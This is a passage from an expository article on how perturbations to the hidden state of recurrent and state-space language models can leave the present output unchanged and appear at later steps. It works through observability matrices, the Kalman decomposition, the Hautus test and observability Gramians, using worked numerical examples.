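# Delayed output effects of hidden-state perturbations in recurrent and state-space models

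## How can a change to the hidden state miss the present output and appear later?

A recurrent model processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Whatever the model retains about earlier inputs sits in that list, since the model never goes back to the inputs themselves. In the linear case two equations describe the whole arrangement:

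h_(t+1) = A h_t + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

The vector h_t is the hidden state at step t, x_t is the input, and y_t is the output. The matrix A carries the state forward to the next step, B feeds the input into it, and C, the readout, computes the output from it. Control engineers have described physical systems this way since about 1960, and machine-learning models that use this form are called state-space models.

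The output depends on the state only through C, so a change to the state that C maps to zero does not affect the present output. But A acts on the whole state, and after one or more steps it may turn the change into one that C does not map to zero. Researchers who alter a hidden state to find out what it does will miss this delayed effect if they check only the output at the same step.

### Which models carry a hidden state

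A classical recurrent network adds weighted copies of the old state and the new input, then passes the sum through a squashing function such as tanh. The textbook example reads text letter by letter and predicts the next letter. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs) add gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much of the state carries over to the next step. With these gates, an LSTM can keep track of an open quotation mark across a long sentence, for example. Mamba and its successors update the state linearly but compute the coefficients of the update and the readout from the current token, so a name can change the state a lot and a filler word very little. Hybrids combine recurrent layers with attention layers, which keep a separate record of every past token. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

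Recurrent layers in hybrids often use linear attention, a close relative of Mamba, and keep their state as a matrix that associates keys with values. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such layer, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up the value already stored under the token's key and writes only the difference between that value and the new one into the state. Old content also decays, at a separate rate for each row of the matrix.

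Recurrent layers now appear in some of the largest open models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 59 releases from 14 model lineages. No listed release from before 2025 has recurrent layers, but of the 43 from 2025 and 2026 whose design is public, 15 have them. The list is hand-picked, so this fraction does not estimate market share. The table shows a selection from the list.

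| Released | Model | Recurrent layers | Recurrent to attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01 | Lightning Attention | 7:1 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 | Mamba | not given |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 |
| February 2026 | MiniCPM-SALA | Lightning Attention | 3:1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention | 3:1 |
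| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Gated DeltaNet | 3:1 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | 34:11 |

The three Nemotron 3 models are all hybrids of Mamba and attention, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The largest, described in NVIDIA's later report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters in 108 layers.

Tan and colleagues also compared eleven high-scoring open-weight models as of September 22, 2026, and all of them still used some kind of attention. Five also had recurrent layers (Kimi K3, three Qwen3.8 models and GLM-5.3-Flash). *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the purely recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV had fewer than 15 billion parameters. MiniMax used recurrent layers in two 2025 models but dropped them in MiniMax-M2 and MiniMax-M3.

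### Perturbation, lag and the null space of the readout

A perturbation is a change δ that a researcher makes to the hidden state at one step, after which the model runs on. To measure its effect, the researcher runs the model twice on the same inputs, once from the state h and once from h + δ, and subtracts. (Feeding both runs the same fixed inputs goes by the name of teacher forcing.) The term B x_t occurs in both runs and cancels. After one step the two states differ by Aδ, after two steps by A²δ, and after j steps by A^j δ. The outputs then differ by

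C A^j δ

The lag j is the number of steps between the perturbation and the output being examined. At lag 0, the model computes the output from the perturbed state, and the change in that output, Cδ, is the immediate effect. A change at lag 1 or later is a delayed effect. A horizon of k covers the outputs at lags 0 to k−1, so a horizon of 1 covers only the immediate output.

An ablation is a perturbation that removes part of the hidden state. To ablate the direction of a unit vector v, the researcher subtracts the projection of the state h onto v, so the perturbation is δ = −v(vᵀh). Its size therefore depends on the state at that moment. If h has no component along v, the ablation changes nothing at any lag, even if it would change the output on other inputs.

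The perturbations δ with Cδ = 0 form the null space of the readout. Each row of C has one weight for each number in the state, and Cδ = 0 means that the weighted sum of the changes is zero for every row. This makes δ perpendicular to every row of C, which is why it is called "orthogonal to the readout". Such a perturbation can still change cells that C weights. For example, if the output is the sum of two cells, adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the output unchanged.

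When a state has n numbers and the output has m, the null space has at least n − m dimensions, which in large models is nearly all of them. For one head of a Gated DeltaNet layer, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, write the update and the readout as

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

oᵀ = qᵀS′

The state S is a 128 by 128 matrix, and v is the value that the token writes. The factor α(I − βkkᵀ) replaces A, βkvᵀ replaces B x_t, and qᵀ replaces C. Unlike the plain linear model, the layer computes new values of α, β, k, v and q for each token. Its readout maps 16,384 numbers to 128, so at any one token S′ can change in 16,256 independent directions without affecting the head's output. The proportion is the same in the Mamba layers of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, at 127 dimensions in every 128. Each of these layers has 256 heads, and each head reads 64 outputs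 from a 128 by 64 state.

A change in a random direction would still nearly always alter the output a little, because it would have a small component outside the null space. On average, that component would account for only 1/128 of the change's squared length. The layers above receive nothing from the state at that token except this layer's output, so a change that doesn't alter that output doesn't alter the model's present prediction of the next word either.

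### The two-cell example

The smallest model with a delayed effect has a two-cell state, (a, b), and outputs a. Each step copies b into a and sets b to zero. In matrix form, A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and C is the row (1, 0).

From the state (a, b) = (3, 5), the outputs are 3, 5 and then zeros. Adding 1 to b makes the state (3, 6) and the outputs 3, 6 and then zeros, so the change has an effect of 0 at lag 0, 1 at lag 1 and 0 afterwards. The formula gives the same result. With δ = (0, 1), Cδ is 0, and Aδ is (1, 0), so CAδ is 1. A²δ is zero, so later outputs don't change. Adding 1 to a instead has an effect of 1 at lag 0 and none later, because the next step overwrites a.

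Ablating b is more drastic. It changes the outputs from 3, 5, 0 to 3, 0, 0, leaving the present output unchanged and reducing the next one to zero.

The example has no inputs, but adding them would not change the effects of perturbing b. If each step also wrote the new input into b, the model would be a delay line that outputs every input two steps after it arrives. The inputs would be the same with and without the perturbation, so they would cancel in the subtraction.

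A second model could have the same two cells and the same readout, but clear both cells at each step without copying anything. In that model, adding 1 to b has no effect on the output at any lag. Because the two models share C, the immediate effect of any perturbation δ is Cδ in both. An experiment that measures only lag 0 therefore can't distinguish the model in which b determines the next output from the one in which b does nothing.

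If a linear model holds a value for later that must not affect the present output, it has to store that value in the null space of C. For the value to have no effect on the output for ten steps and then appear, its direction δ must satisfy C A^j δ = 0 for lags j = 0 to 9 and C A^10 δ ≠ 0 at lag 10.

### What a perturbation experiment tests

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds, the state contains that information, but the information could be a by-product that doesn't affect any output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers perturb the state by changing or removing the direction that encodes the property, then let the model run on and check whether its outputs differ.

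Fu and colleagues did both on Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid with 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and six attention layers. They gave the model invented personal histories that contained private facts and rules for answering certain commands. Their probes received 8,192 numbers, or 0.174 percent of the recurrent state. In two runs, a probe identified which of four private conditions a history contained for 84 and 89 percent of people held out of training, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Accuracy was only 35 and 41 percent for the rule that governed a command named VERIFY.

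For the intervention, they paired histories that differed in the VERIFY rule. Before the user's next turn began, they replaced the recurrent state from one history with the state from the other, the donor. They left the attention cache, the attention layers' record of past tokens, unchanged. This matters in a hybrid model because the recurrent state and the cache may both hold the same fact. They then let the model process the query and measured its preference for the donor's answer over the original one in logits, the raw scores that a language model converts to probabilities. The preference moved toward the donor's answer in all 384 pairs, by 1.811 logits on average. Copying a state onto itself produced no shift. The mean shift was still 1.587 logits when 24 turns of public dialogue separated the private history from the swap.

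The probe could barely decode the rule, yet the rule consistently affected the answer. This gap is partly because the probe used a tiny, coarsely rounded sample, while the swap exchanged the recurrent state in every layer. The swap shows that the state influenced the later decision, but it was too broad to identify which direction in the state was responsible, and a shift in preference does not always change the answer.

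They made the swap before the query, so the result also depended on scoring the output after it. At the swap, the model had no VERIFY command to answer, so its output there could not have shown the choice between the two answers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes a similar separation in time in hybrid language models. In these models, linear-attention layers carry the retrieval target in their recurrent state and, at the final position of the text, build the representation from which an attention layer forms its query. An edit to that state at an earlier token can reveal the state's role in retrieval only if the score covers the final position. Scoring only the immediate output risks a false null result, in which an intervention seems to have no effect but does affect outputs elsewhere.

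### The causal and the inferential reading

Control theorists reached the same mathematics from a different question. Around 1960, Rudolf Kálmán asked when an engineer can infer a system's internal state from its outputs alone, and he called a system that allows this observable. This inference doesn't require intervening on the system. A perturbation experiment tests a causal claim, that the outputs would have differed if the state had been different.

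In a linear model, the observability matrix O_k determines both which perturbations affect the outputs over a horizon of k steps and which hidden states an observer can distinguish from those outputs. O_k is formed by stacking the blocks C, CA and so on up to CA^(k−1). The observer knows the inputs and can subtract their contribution from the stacked outputs, which leaves O_k h, where h is the hidden state at the start of the horizon. A perturbation δ to h changes the outputs by O_k δ, and the observer cannot distinguish two states h and h′ exactly when O_k(h′ − h) = 0. The perturbations that have no effect within the horizon are therefore exactly the differences between states that the observer cannot distinguish within it.

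In the two-cell model, O_1 is the row (1, 0), so the first output is a, and a change to b does not affect it. O_2 is the identity matrix, so the first two outputs are a and b, in that order. The observer can recover the whole state from these two outputs, and every perturbation changes at least one of them.

This match holds for the state as a whole but can fail for a single direction. Suppose two cells, a and b, keep their values forever and the output is a + b. Adding 1 to a raises every output by 1, so a has a causal effect. But the outputs can't reveal a, because the states (3, 5) and (5, 3) both produce 8 forever. Perturbing along a direction v has an effect within the horizon if O_k v is not zero. Recovering the state's component along v requires the stronger condition that v be orthogonal to every perturbation that O_k sends to zero. In this example, v must be orthogonal to (1, −1),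 and the direction of a is not. Perturbing a component that can be recovered from the outputs therefore always changes them, but the converse fails. Neither condition applies to a probe, which takes the state itself as input and can succeed on a direction that changes no output at any lag.

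## Which perturbations can reach the output within a given number of steps?

In a linear model whose state matrix A and output matrix C stay the same at every step, we can determine exactly which perturbations reach the output within a given number of steps. A perturbation δ to the state changes the output j steps later by C A^j δ. This change does not depend on the inputs or the state before the perturbation, so one calculation covers every input sequence.

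The observability matrix O_k stacks the blocks C, CA, ..., CA^(k−1) and has kp rows and n columns. A perturbation δ has no effect on the output within horizon k when O_k δ = 0. These perturbations form the kernel of O_k, called the k-step unobservable subspace N_k. Its dimension is n minus the rank of O_k, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

N_1 is the null space of the readout. Extending the horizon by one step keeps the old equations and adds p new ones, so it can remove perturbations from the subspace but not add any. Each N_k therefore contains N_{k+1}.

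### When a longer horizon stops helping

If one extra step fails to shrink the unobservable subspace, no later step will shrink it either. To see why, split a horizon of k+1 into the present output and the k outputs after it. A perturbation δ has no effect on the present output if Cδ = 0. One step later the states differ by Aδ, and this difference has no effect on the remaining k outputs if it lies in N_k. So

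δ is in N_(k+1) exactly when Cδ = 0 and Aδ is in N_k.

Suppose that N_(k+1) = N_k. A perturbation δ is in N_(k+2) exactly when Cδ = 0 and Aδ is in N_(k+1). Since N_(k+1) = N_k, this is also the condition for δ to be in N_(k+1). So N_(k+2) = N_(k+1), and the same argument applies at every later step.

With the matrices from a Texas A&M University lecture, the unobservable subspace stops shrinking at horizon 2, although the state has four cells. A has rows (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and C is (1, 1, 0, 0). CA and CA² both equal (0, 2, 0, 0), so the subspace has dimension 3 at horizon 1 and dimension 2 from horizon 2 onward. From then on, it consists of all changes to the last two cells, which never feed into the first two.

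The stopping property limits how long an effect can be delayed. Before any output is considered, the space of perturbations that might have no effect has all n dimensions. Each step either removes at least one dimension or leaves the space unchanged, and once a step leaves it unchanged, no later step shrinks it. The shrinking therefore ends after at most n steps, so a perturbation that has no effect at lags 0 to n−1 has no effect at any lag.

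A second proof of this n-step rule shows how later effects depend on earlier ones. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^n is a weighted sum of the lower powers I, A, ..., A^(n−1). From lag n onward, each output change is therefore a weighted sum, with those same weights, of the n changes just before it. If n consecutive changes are zero, all later ones must be zero too, even if the perturbation affected the output earlier.

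Both proofs concern whether an effect is exactly zero, but a non-zero effect can still be too small to measure. The rule also requires A and C to stay fixed, so it can fail in models like Mamba, where the input changes them.

Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, proved the stopping property for a model with one output. If one row in the sequence is a linear combination of the rows before it, so is every later row. The idea of multiplying by a matrix until linear dependence appears is older. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, traced it to the Russian mathematician A. N. Krylov, who used it in 1931 to compute a matrix's characteristic polynomial.

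### A five-cell shift register

In a five-cell shift register whose output is cell 1, the contents move one cell toward the output at each step. Cell 1 takes the value of cell 2, cell 2 takes the value of cell 3, and so on, while the new input enters cell 5. The matrix A has ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Each multiplication by A moves the single 1 in C one place to the right. For k up to 5, the rows of O_k are therefore the first k rows of the identity matrix, and O_k has rank k.

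| Horizon k | Row added to O_k | Rank of O_k | Cells whose changes have no effect yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 4, 5 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 | none |

A change to cell 5 first reaches the output at lag 4, the latest first appearance that the n-step rule allows with five cells. The full change appears at that lag and is gone afterward, because the next step discards the contents of cell 1. An experiment with horizon 4, which covers lags 0 to 3, would show no effect.

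If the readout is at cell 5 instead, each step moves the old contents away from the readout and overwrites cell 5 with the new input. C is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and CA is zero, so O_k has rank 1 at every horizon, and changes to the other four cells never affect the output.

This version also shows why the direction of time matters in defining observability. The test in Kalman's 1960 paper used past outputs to determine the present state. His 1968 lectures called that property constructibility and reserved "observability" for what present and future outputs reveal. The two properties coincide when A is invertible, but a shift register's A is not, because the register discards a cell at each step. With the readout on cell 5, the last five inputs determine the whole state, so the register is constructible. However, it is not observable, and observability determines whether a perturbation affects the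 output.

### How long an observable model can take

The observability index is the smallest horizon at which the unobservable subspace reaches its final size. In an observable model, the final subspace contains only the zero perturbation, so the index is the smallest k for which O_k has rank n. Every nonzero perturbation changes some output within that horizon.

Suppose that the p outputs are independent, meaning that no row of C is a weighted sum of the others. O_k has only kp rows, so its rank cannot reach n until k is at least n/p. For the upper bound, the first block C contributes rank p, and each later block must add at least 1 until the rank reaches n. This takes at most n − p further blocks. Together,

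n/p ≤ observability index ≤ n − p + 1

With four cells and two outputs, the index is at least 2 and at most 3, and shift registers can reach both bounds. Two registers of two cells each, read at their first cells, have an index of 2. A register of three cells and a separate fourth cell together have an index of 3.

With one output, both bounds equal n, so every observable five-cell model with one output has an index of 5. Each of these models also has a direction in which a perturbation first affects the output at lag 4. In the register this direction is cell 5, but in other models it may mix all five cells.

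The upper bound doesn't depend on observability. N_1 has dimension n − p, and the subspace loses at least one dimension per step until it stops shrinking, so no perturbation in a time-invariant linear model can first appear in the output later than lag n − p. Such a model therefore needs at least p + 10 cells to delay a perturbation's first effect on the output until lag 10.

For the large states of current language models, these bounds alone leave a wide range of possible indices. A Gated DeltaNet head in Qwen3.5-2B has 16,384 cells and 128 outputs. If it were time-invariant and observable, its index could be anywhere from 128 to 16,257. Narrowing this range requires looking at the structure of A.

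### Diagonal recurrences

Many state-space layers use a diagonal A, in which each cell is multiplied by its own factor at each step and no cell feeds another. These factors, λ_1 to λ_n, are the eigenvalues of A. With one output and readout entries c_1 to c_n, a perturbation δ changes the output at lag j by

c_1 λ_1^j δ_1 + c_2 λ_2^j δ_2 + ... + c_n λ_n^j δ_n

Row j of O_n, counting from zero, has the entries c_i λ_i^j. Column i is c_i times the powers 1, λ_i, λ_i², ..., so O_n is a Vandermonde matrix with each column scaled by a readout entry. Its determinant is the product of all the c_i and all the differences λ_l − λ_i with i < l. This is non-zero exactly when every readout entry is non-zero and no two eigenvalues are equal, and the model is then observable.

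Distinct eigenvalues suffice because they make the rows of the Vandermonde matrix linearly independent. If the rows were dependent, some weights w_0 to w_(n−1), not all zero, would make the polynomial w_0 + w_1 λ + ... + w_(n−1) λ^(n−1) equal zero at every λ_i. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most n−1 would then have n distinct roots, which is impossible.

If three cells have eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and the output is their sum, the perturbation (1, −2, 1) doesn't change the output at lag 0 (1 − 2 + 1 = 0) or lag 1 (0.9 − 1 + 0.1 = 0). At lag 2 it changes the output by 0.81 − 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.32. All three cells are perturbed from the start, but their contributions to the output cancel until lag 2, when they no longer do because the cells decay at different rates.

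Which ablations can have a purely delayed effect depends on the recurrence. In this diagonal model, changing a single cell i by δ_i changes the present output by c_i δ_i. If c_i is non-zero, the change reaches the output immediately, and if c_i is zero, it never does. Ablating one cell at a time therefore never has a purely delayed effect in this model, but ablating a direction that mixes cells can. In the shift register, ablating any single cell except the first has only a delayed effect.

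Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, extended the diagonal case to several outputs and to any A with distinct eigenvalues. Such an A is diagonal in the basis of its eigenvectors. In that basis, the readout column for an eigenvector v is Cv, and the model is observable exactly when none of these columns is zero. Gilbert worked in continuous time, where a differential equation replaces the step-by-step update. The rank test is the same there, but the blocks C, CA, CA² and so on map the state to the output and its successive derivatives at one instant, rather than to outputs at successive lags.

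Distinct eigenvalues can be very close. With eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.899 and a readout that adds the two cells, the perturbation (1, −1) changes the output at lag 1 by only 0.001. The model still passes the rank test, which does not measure the size of an effect.

### What repeated eigenvalues do

If two cells of a diagonal model share the eigenvalue λ, a perturbation to them changes a single output at lag j by λ^j (c_1 δ_1 + c_2 δ_2). The sum in parentheses doesn't depend on j, so a perturbation that makes it zero, such as (c_2, −c_1), never affects the output. With one output, the final rank of O_k is the number of distinct eigenvalues that have at least one cell with a non-zero readout entry.

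More outputs can separate cells with the same eigenvalue. For each eigenvalue, the columns of C that belong to its cells must be linearly independent, so an eigenvalue shared by q cells needs at least q outputs. This condition follows from a lemma in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963). Kalman stated the lemma for inputs and left the version for outputs to the reader. It follows from his principle of duality, by which transposing A and exchanging the roles of B and C turns a theorem about which states the inputs can control into one about observability.

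Repeated eigenvalues limit the rank of O_k for a Gated DeltaNet head if its inputs make it compute the same coefficients at every step. The update then multiplies each of the state's 128 columns by the fixed matrix A = α(I − βkkᵀ), and the readout multiplies each column by qᵀ. If the key k has length 1, A has the eigenvalue α(1 − β) once and α with multiplicity 127. Every row qᵀA^j is a combination of qᵀ and kᵀ, so O_k has rank at most 2 for each column, and the index is at most 2.

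If k and q were the same for every token, at least 126 of every 128 dimensions, or 16,128 of the head's 16,384, would never affect its output. The layer actually computes new values of k and q for each token, so these dimensions can affect the output later.

The rule about repeated eigenvalues holds for diagonal matrices, so it does not apply to the shift register, which is observable from one output even though all five of its eigenvalues are zero. No change of coordinates can make the register's A diagonal. It forms a single Jordan block, a chain of cells with the same eigenvalue in which each cell feeds the next. The cells' contents reach the readout at different lags, so a single output can separate them. By duality, a result in Kalman's 1960 paper implies that some single readout makes a model observable exactly when no two Jordan blocks of A share an eigenvalue. In a diagonal matrix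 every cell is its own block, so if an eigenvalue repeats, no single readout can make the model observable.

Eigenvalues that are distinct in continuous time can also coincide after sampling, which matters for state-space layers that discretize a differential equation. Kalman gave an example with oscillations of 1 and 2 radians per second, sampled every 2π/3 seconds. Between samples, the first advances by 120 degrees and the second by 240, which is equivalent to going back by 120. Each real oscillation has a pair of eigenvalues, one for forward and one for backward rotation, so the two pairs are the same after sampling. A single output then can't distinguish the oscillations, although it could in continuous time.

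### The Hautus test

The Hautus test checks observability without computing high powers of A. A model is observable exactly when no eigenvector of A lies in the null space of C. Equivalently, the matrix formed by stacking λI − A on top of C must have rank n for every complex λ. Only the eigenvalues of A need checking, since λI − A already has rank n for any other λ.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If Av = λv and Cv = 0, then C A^j v = λ^j Cv = 0 at every lag j, so perturbing along v never affects the output. If v is complex, perturbing along its real or imaginary part never affects the output either.

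For the converse, suppose the final unobservable subspace contains a non-zero perturbation. If δ is in this subspace, so is Aδ, because the effects of Aδ are those of δ from lag 1 onward. A therefore maps the subspace into itself and must have an eigenvector there, possibly a complex one. C sends this eigenvector to zero because it sends everything in the subspace to zero.

For the shift register, the only eigenvector of A, up to scaling, is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a change to cell 1 that the next step erases. The register is therefore observable with a readout on cell 1, which detects this change, but not with a readout on cell 5, which misses it. The eigenvector test doesn't give the lag at which an effect appears. Registers of five and five thousand cells both pass when read from cell 1, and only O_k gives the horizon each one needs.

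The test is also called the Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, after three researchers who published versions of it between 1966 and 1969. A Lund University (2019) lecture gives the eigenvector and rank forms for inputs, and the forms for outputs follow by duality. Kalman credited the eigenvector form to W. Hahn in his 1968 lectures. Gilbert's condition that no column Cv may be zero is the special case for distinct eigenvalues.

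### The Kalman decomposition

When a model is not observable, a change of coordinates can separate the part of its state that affects the output from the part that does not. The Kalman decomposition also separates the reachable states, which inputs can produce starting from a zero state, from the rest. The reachable states are the linear combinations of the columns of B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B.

The result is four groups of coordinates, z_1 to z_4. A Stanford University lecture writes out their equations in continuous time. In discrete time, with a prime for the next step, they become

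z_1′ = A_11 z_1 + A_12 z_2 + A_13 z_3 + A_14 z_4 + B_1 x

z_2′ = A_22 z_2 + A_24 z_4 + B_2 x

z_3′ = A_33 z_3 + A_34 z_4

z_4′ = A_44 z_4

y = C_2 z_2 + C_4 z_4

| Coordinates | Can inputs change them? | Does some later or present output depend on them? |
|---|---|---|
| z_1 | yes | no |
| z_2 | yes | yes |
| z_3 | no | no |
| z_4 | no | yes |

The unobservable groups z_1 and z_3 may receive contributions from z_2 and z_4 but never contribute to them. Inputs reach z_1, so a probe can still decode past inputs from it.

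If the model starts from a zero state, the group z_4 stays at zero whatever the inputs, so ablating it has no effect on the outputs. Adding a vector to z_4 does change the outputs, but it puts the model in a state that no input sequence could have produced. The experiment therefore shows that the perturbation has a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the model uses z_4 when it processes inputs.

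Kalman's 1963 paper describes an electrical circuit in which some perturbations reach the output at once and others never do. The circuit contains an inductor and a capacitor. Its input is a voltage, its output is the current into the circuit, and its state consists of the inductor's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge. With the matching component values Kalman chose, the current depends on the difference between flux and charge but not on their sum, and the voltage changes only the sum. Starting from rest, the circuit therefore behaves from outside like a resistor, although the sum stores information about past voltages. Raising the flux alone changes the current at once, but raising flux and charge by the same amount never changes it.

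Kalman first published the decomposition in 1962, in *Canonical Structure of Linear Dynamical Systems*. In the 1963 paper he acknowledged that Gilbert's work came earlier and had been instrumental in establishing the theorem. Gilbert gave the same division into four parts for systems with distinct eigenvalues.

The matrices A and C determine the unobservable subspace, but they do not determine a unique observable one. Any complementary subspace can serve as the observable part, and Kalman noted in 1968 that choosing the orthogonal complement would be an arbitrary convention. If δ is any perturbation and u is an unobservable one, then δ and δ + u produce identical output changes at every lag. When an experiment finds an effect along δ, the outputs alone therefore can't show whether the model uses δ or another direction δ + u.

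## How large is a delayed effect, and when does it peak?

The diagonal model with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.899, whose output is the sum of its two cells, passes the rank test. Yet the perturbation (1, −1) never changes the output by more than 0.004, while (1, 1) changes it by 2 immediately. The squared changes summed over all lags are 0.00026 and 20.95 respectively, a ratio of about 80,000. Many language models run in bfloat16, a number format whose values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so rounding alone could hide the smaller effect.

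### The observability Gramian

The sum of squared output changes measures the total effect of a perturbation δ. Since the change at lag j is C A^j δ, the sum over horizon k equals δᵀQ_k δ, where

Q_k = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + ... + (A^(k−1))ᵀCᵀC A^(k−1)

The matrix Q_k is the finite-horizon observability Gramian. It equals O_kᵀO_k, so it has the same kernel as O_k, but its size stays n × n however long the horizon is. Neuroscientists who study motor-control networks call the total effect of a fixed-size perturbation along a direction that direction's prospective potency.

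A is stable if all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. In that case the terms shrink fast enough for Q_k to approach a finite limit Q, the infinite-horizon Gramian. Finding Q doesn't require adding infinitely many terms. All the terms after CᵀC form the same sum again, with an extra Aᵀ on the left and an extra A on the right, so

Q = CᵀC + AᵀQA

This is the discrete Lyapunov equation, which is linear in the entries of Q and has exactly one solution when A is stable. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) solve it to help decide which parts of a model's state to remove.

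For a single perturbation, the equation becomes

δᵀQδ = |Cδ|² + (Aδ)ᵀQ(Aδ)

The total effect of δ is its squared immediate effect plus the total effect of Aδ, which is what remains of δ one step later. *Lecture 13 Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019) explains the continuous-time version in terms of energy and dissipation. In discrete time, a perturbation starts with energy δᵀQδ and loses |Cδ|² at lag 0. If it has no immediate effect, all its energy remains for later lags. After k steps, the remaining energy is (A^k δ)ᵀQ(A^k δ), which is the part of the total effect that a horizon of k leaves out.

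### Two modes that decay at different rates

Suppose a model has two cells that shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step, and its output is their sum. Each cell is a mode, meaning a pattern that the update only multiplies by a number. The perturbation (1, −1) changes the output at lag j by

0.9^j − 0.5^j

At lags 0 to 4 the changes are 0, 0.4, 0.56, 0.604 and 0.594. The effect peaks at lag 3 and then fades at nearly the rate of the slower mode, reaching 0.35 at lag 10.

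An ablation can produce this pattern. Removing the direction (1, −1) from a state replaces both cells with their average, so the state (3, 1) becomes (2, 2). Both states give an output of 4, but the next three outputs are 3.2, 2.68 and 2.312 without the ablation and 2.8, 2.12 and 1.708 with it.

For a stable diagonal model with one output, the entry of Q in row i and column l is c_i c_l / (1 − λ_i λ_l). Here Q has rows (5.26, 1.82) and (1.82, 1.33). The total effect of (1, −1) is 5.26 + 1.33 − 2 × 1.82, which is 2.96 when computed from the unrounded entries. For (1, 1) the last term is added instead of subtracted, and the total is 10.23. The total for (1, −1), which has no immediate effect, is therefore about 29 percent of the total for (1, 1).

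| Horizon k | Total effect of (1, −1) | Total effect of (1, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 5.96 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.19 | 8.33 | 14% |
| 10 | 2.32 | 9.59 | 24% |
| 20 | 2.88 | 10.16 | 28% |
| infinite | 2.96 | 10.23 | 29% |

A short horizon underestimates both totals, especially the delayed one. Reaching 95 percent of the total takes a horizon of 12 for (1, 1) and 17 for (1, −1).

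### What the eigenvectors and eigenvalues mean

The Gramian is symmetric, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the total effect of a perturbation of length 1 along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total effect that any perturbation of length 1 can have, and a perturbation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero never affects the output. The average total effect over all directions is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by n. The rank of O_k is only the number of eigenvalues of Q_k that are above zero.

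In the two-mode model, the eigenvalues of Q are 5.98 and 0.62. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue, (0.93, 0.36), lies mostly along the slow mode. At horizon 1, the strongest direction is (0.71, 0.71) because the readout weights both modes equally. As the horizon grows, the strongest direction turns toward the slow mode, which keeps its contents longer.

The direction with the smallest total effect is (0.36, −0.93). A perturbation of length 1 along it changes the present output by −0.57 and has a total effect of 0.62. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) has no immediate effect but a total effect of 1.48. Ranking these two directions by their immediate effects would therefore put them in the wrong order.

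These comparisons depend on the units of the cells. If a researcher records one cell in units ten times larger, the same physical change has a different length and Q has different eigenvalues and eigenvectors, but the total effect of that change stays the same. Ranking directions by the effect of a fixed-size change is therefore informative only if that size is realistic for every direction. A network may never vary by a whole unit along a direction with a large eigenvalue.

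### Transport, rotation and cancellation

The Gramian gives the total effect but not its timing. The timing and size of a delayed effect depend on which of several mechanisms causes the delay.

In a shift register, an effect is delayed because the change must move from cell to cell before it reaches the output. For the five-cell register read at cell 1, the infinite-horizon Gramian is the identity matrix, so a unit change to any cell has the same total effect, though only cell 1's is immediate. If each transfer multiplies the contents by a gain g, a unit change to cell 5 reaches the output at lag 4 with size g⁴, which is about 0.06 for a gain of 0.5 and 16 for a gain of 2. The eigenvalues of A are all zero whatever the gain, so the size of the effect can't be determined from them.

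Rotation can also bring a change into the readout. Suppose each step turns a two-cell state by 10 degrees and shrinks it by 2 percent, and the output is cell 1. Adding 1 to cell 2 then changes the output at lag j by

0.98^j sin(10° × j)

The effect of the change to cell 2 peaks at 0.838 at lag 8, returns to zero at lag 18, and is −0.58 by lag 27. Over all lags, its total effect is 94 percent of that of the same change to cell 1. An experiment that measured only the output at lag 18 would find no effect, although the change affects outputs at earlier and later lags.

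In the two-mode model, the effect is delayed because the two modes cancel in the output until the faster one decays. The effect on the output grows until lag 3, even though the difference between the two states shrinks from a length of 1.41 to 0.74 over the same period. The timing of the peak depends on the decay rates. If the slower mode is multiplied by 0.99 per step instead of 0.9, the peak moves from lag 3 to lag 6 and rises to 0.926, and (1, −1) has 86 percent of the total effect of (1, 1).

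### Transient growth in non-normal matrices

A matrix A is normal if AᵀA = AAᵀ, or equivalently if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, which may be complex. Symmetric matrices, rotations and diagonal matrices are all normal. If a normal matrix is also stable, every change to the state gets shorter at each step. A delayed effect can still exceed the immediate effect of the same perturbation, as in the two-mode model, but it cannot exceed the largest immediate effect of any perturbation of the same length.

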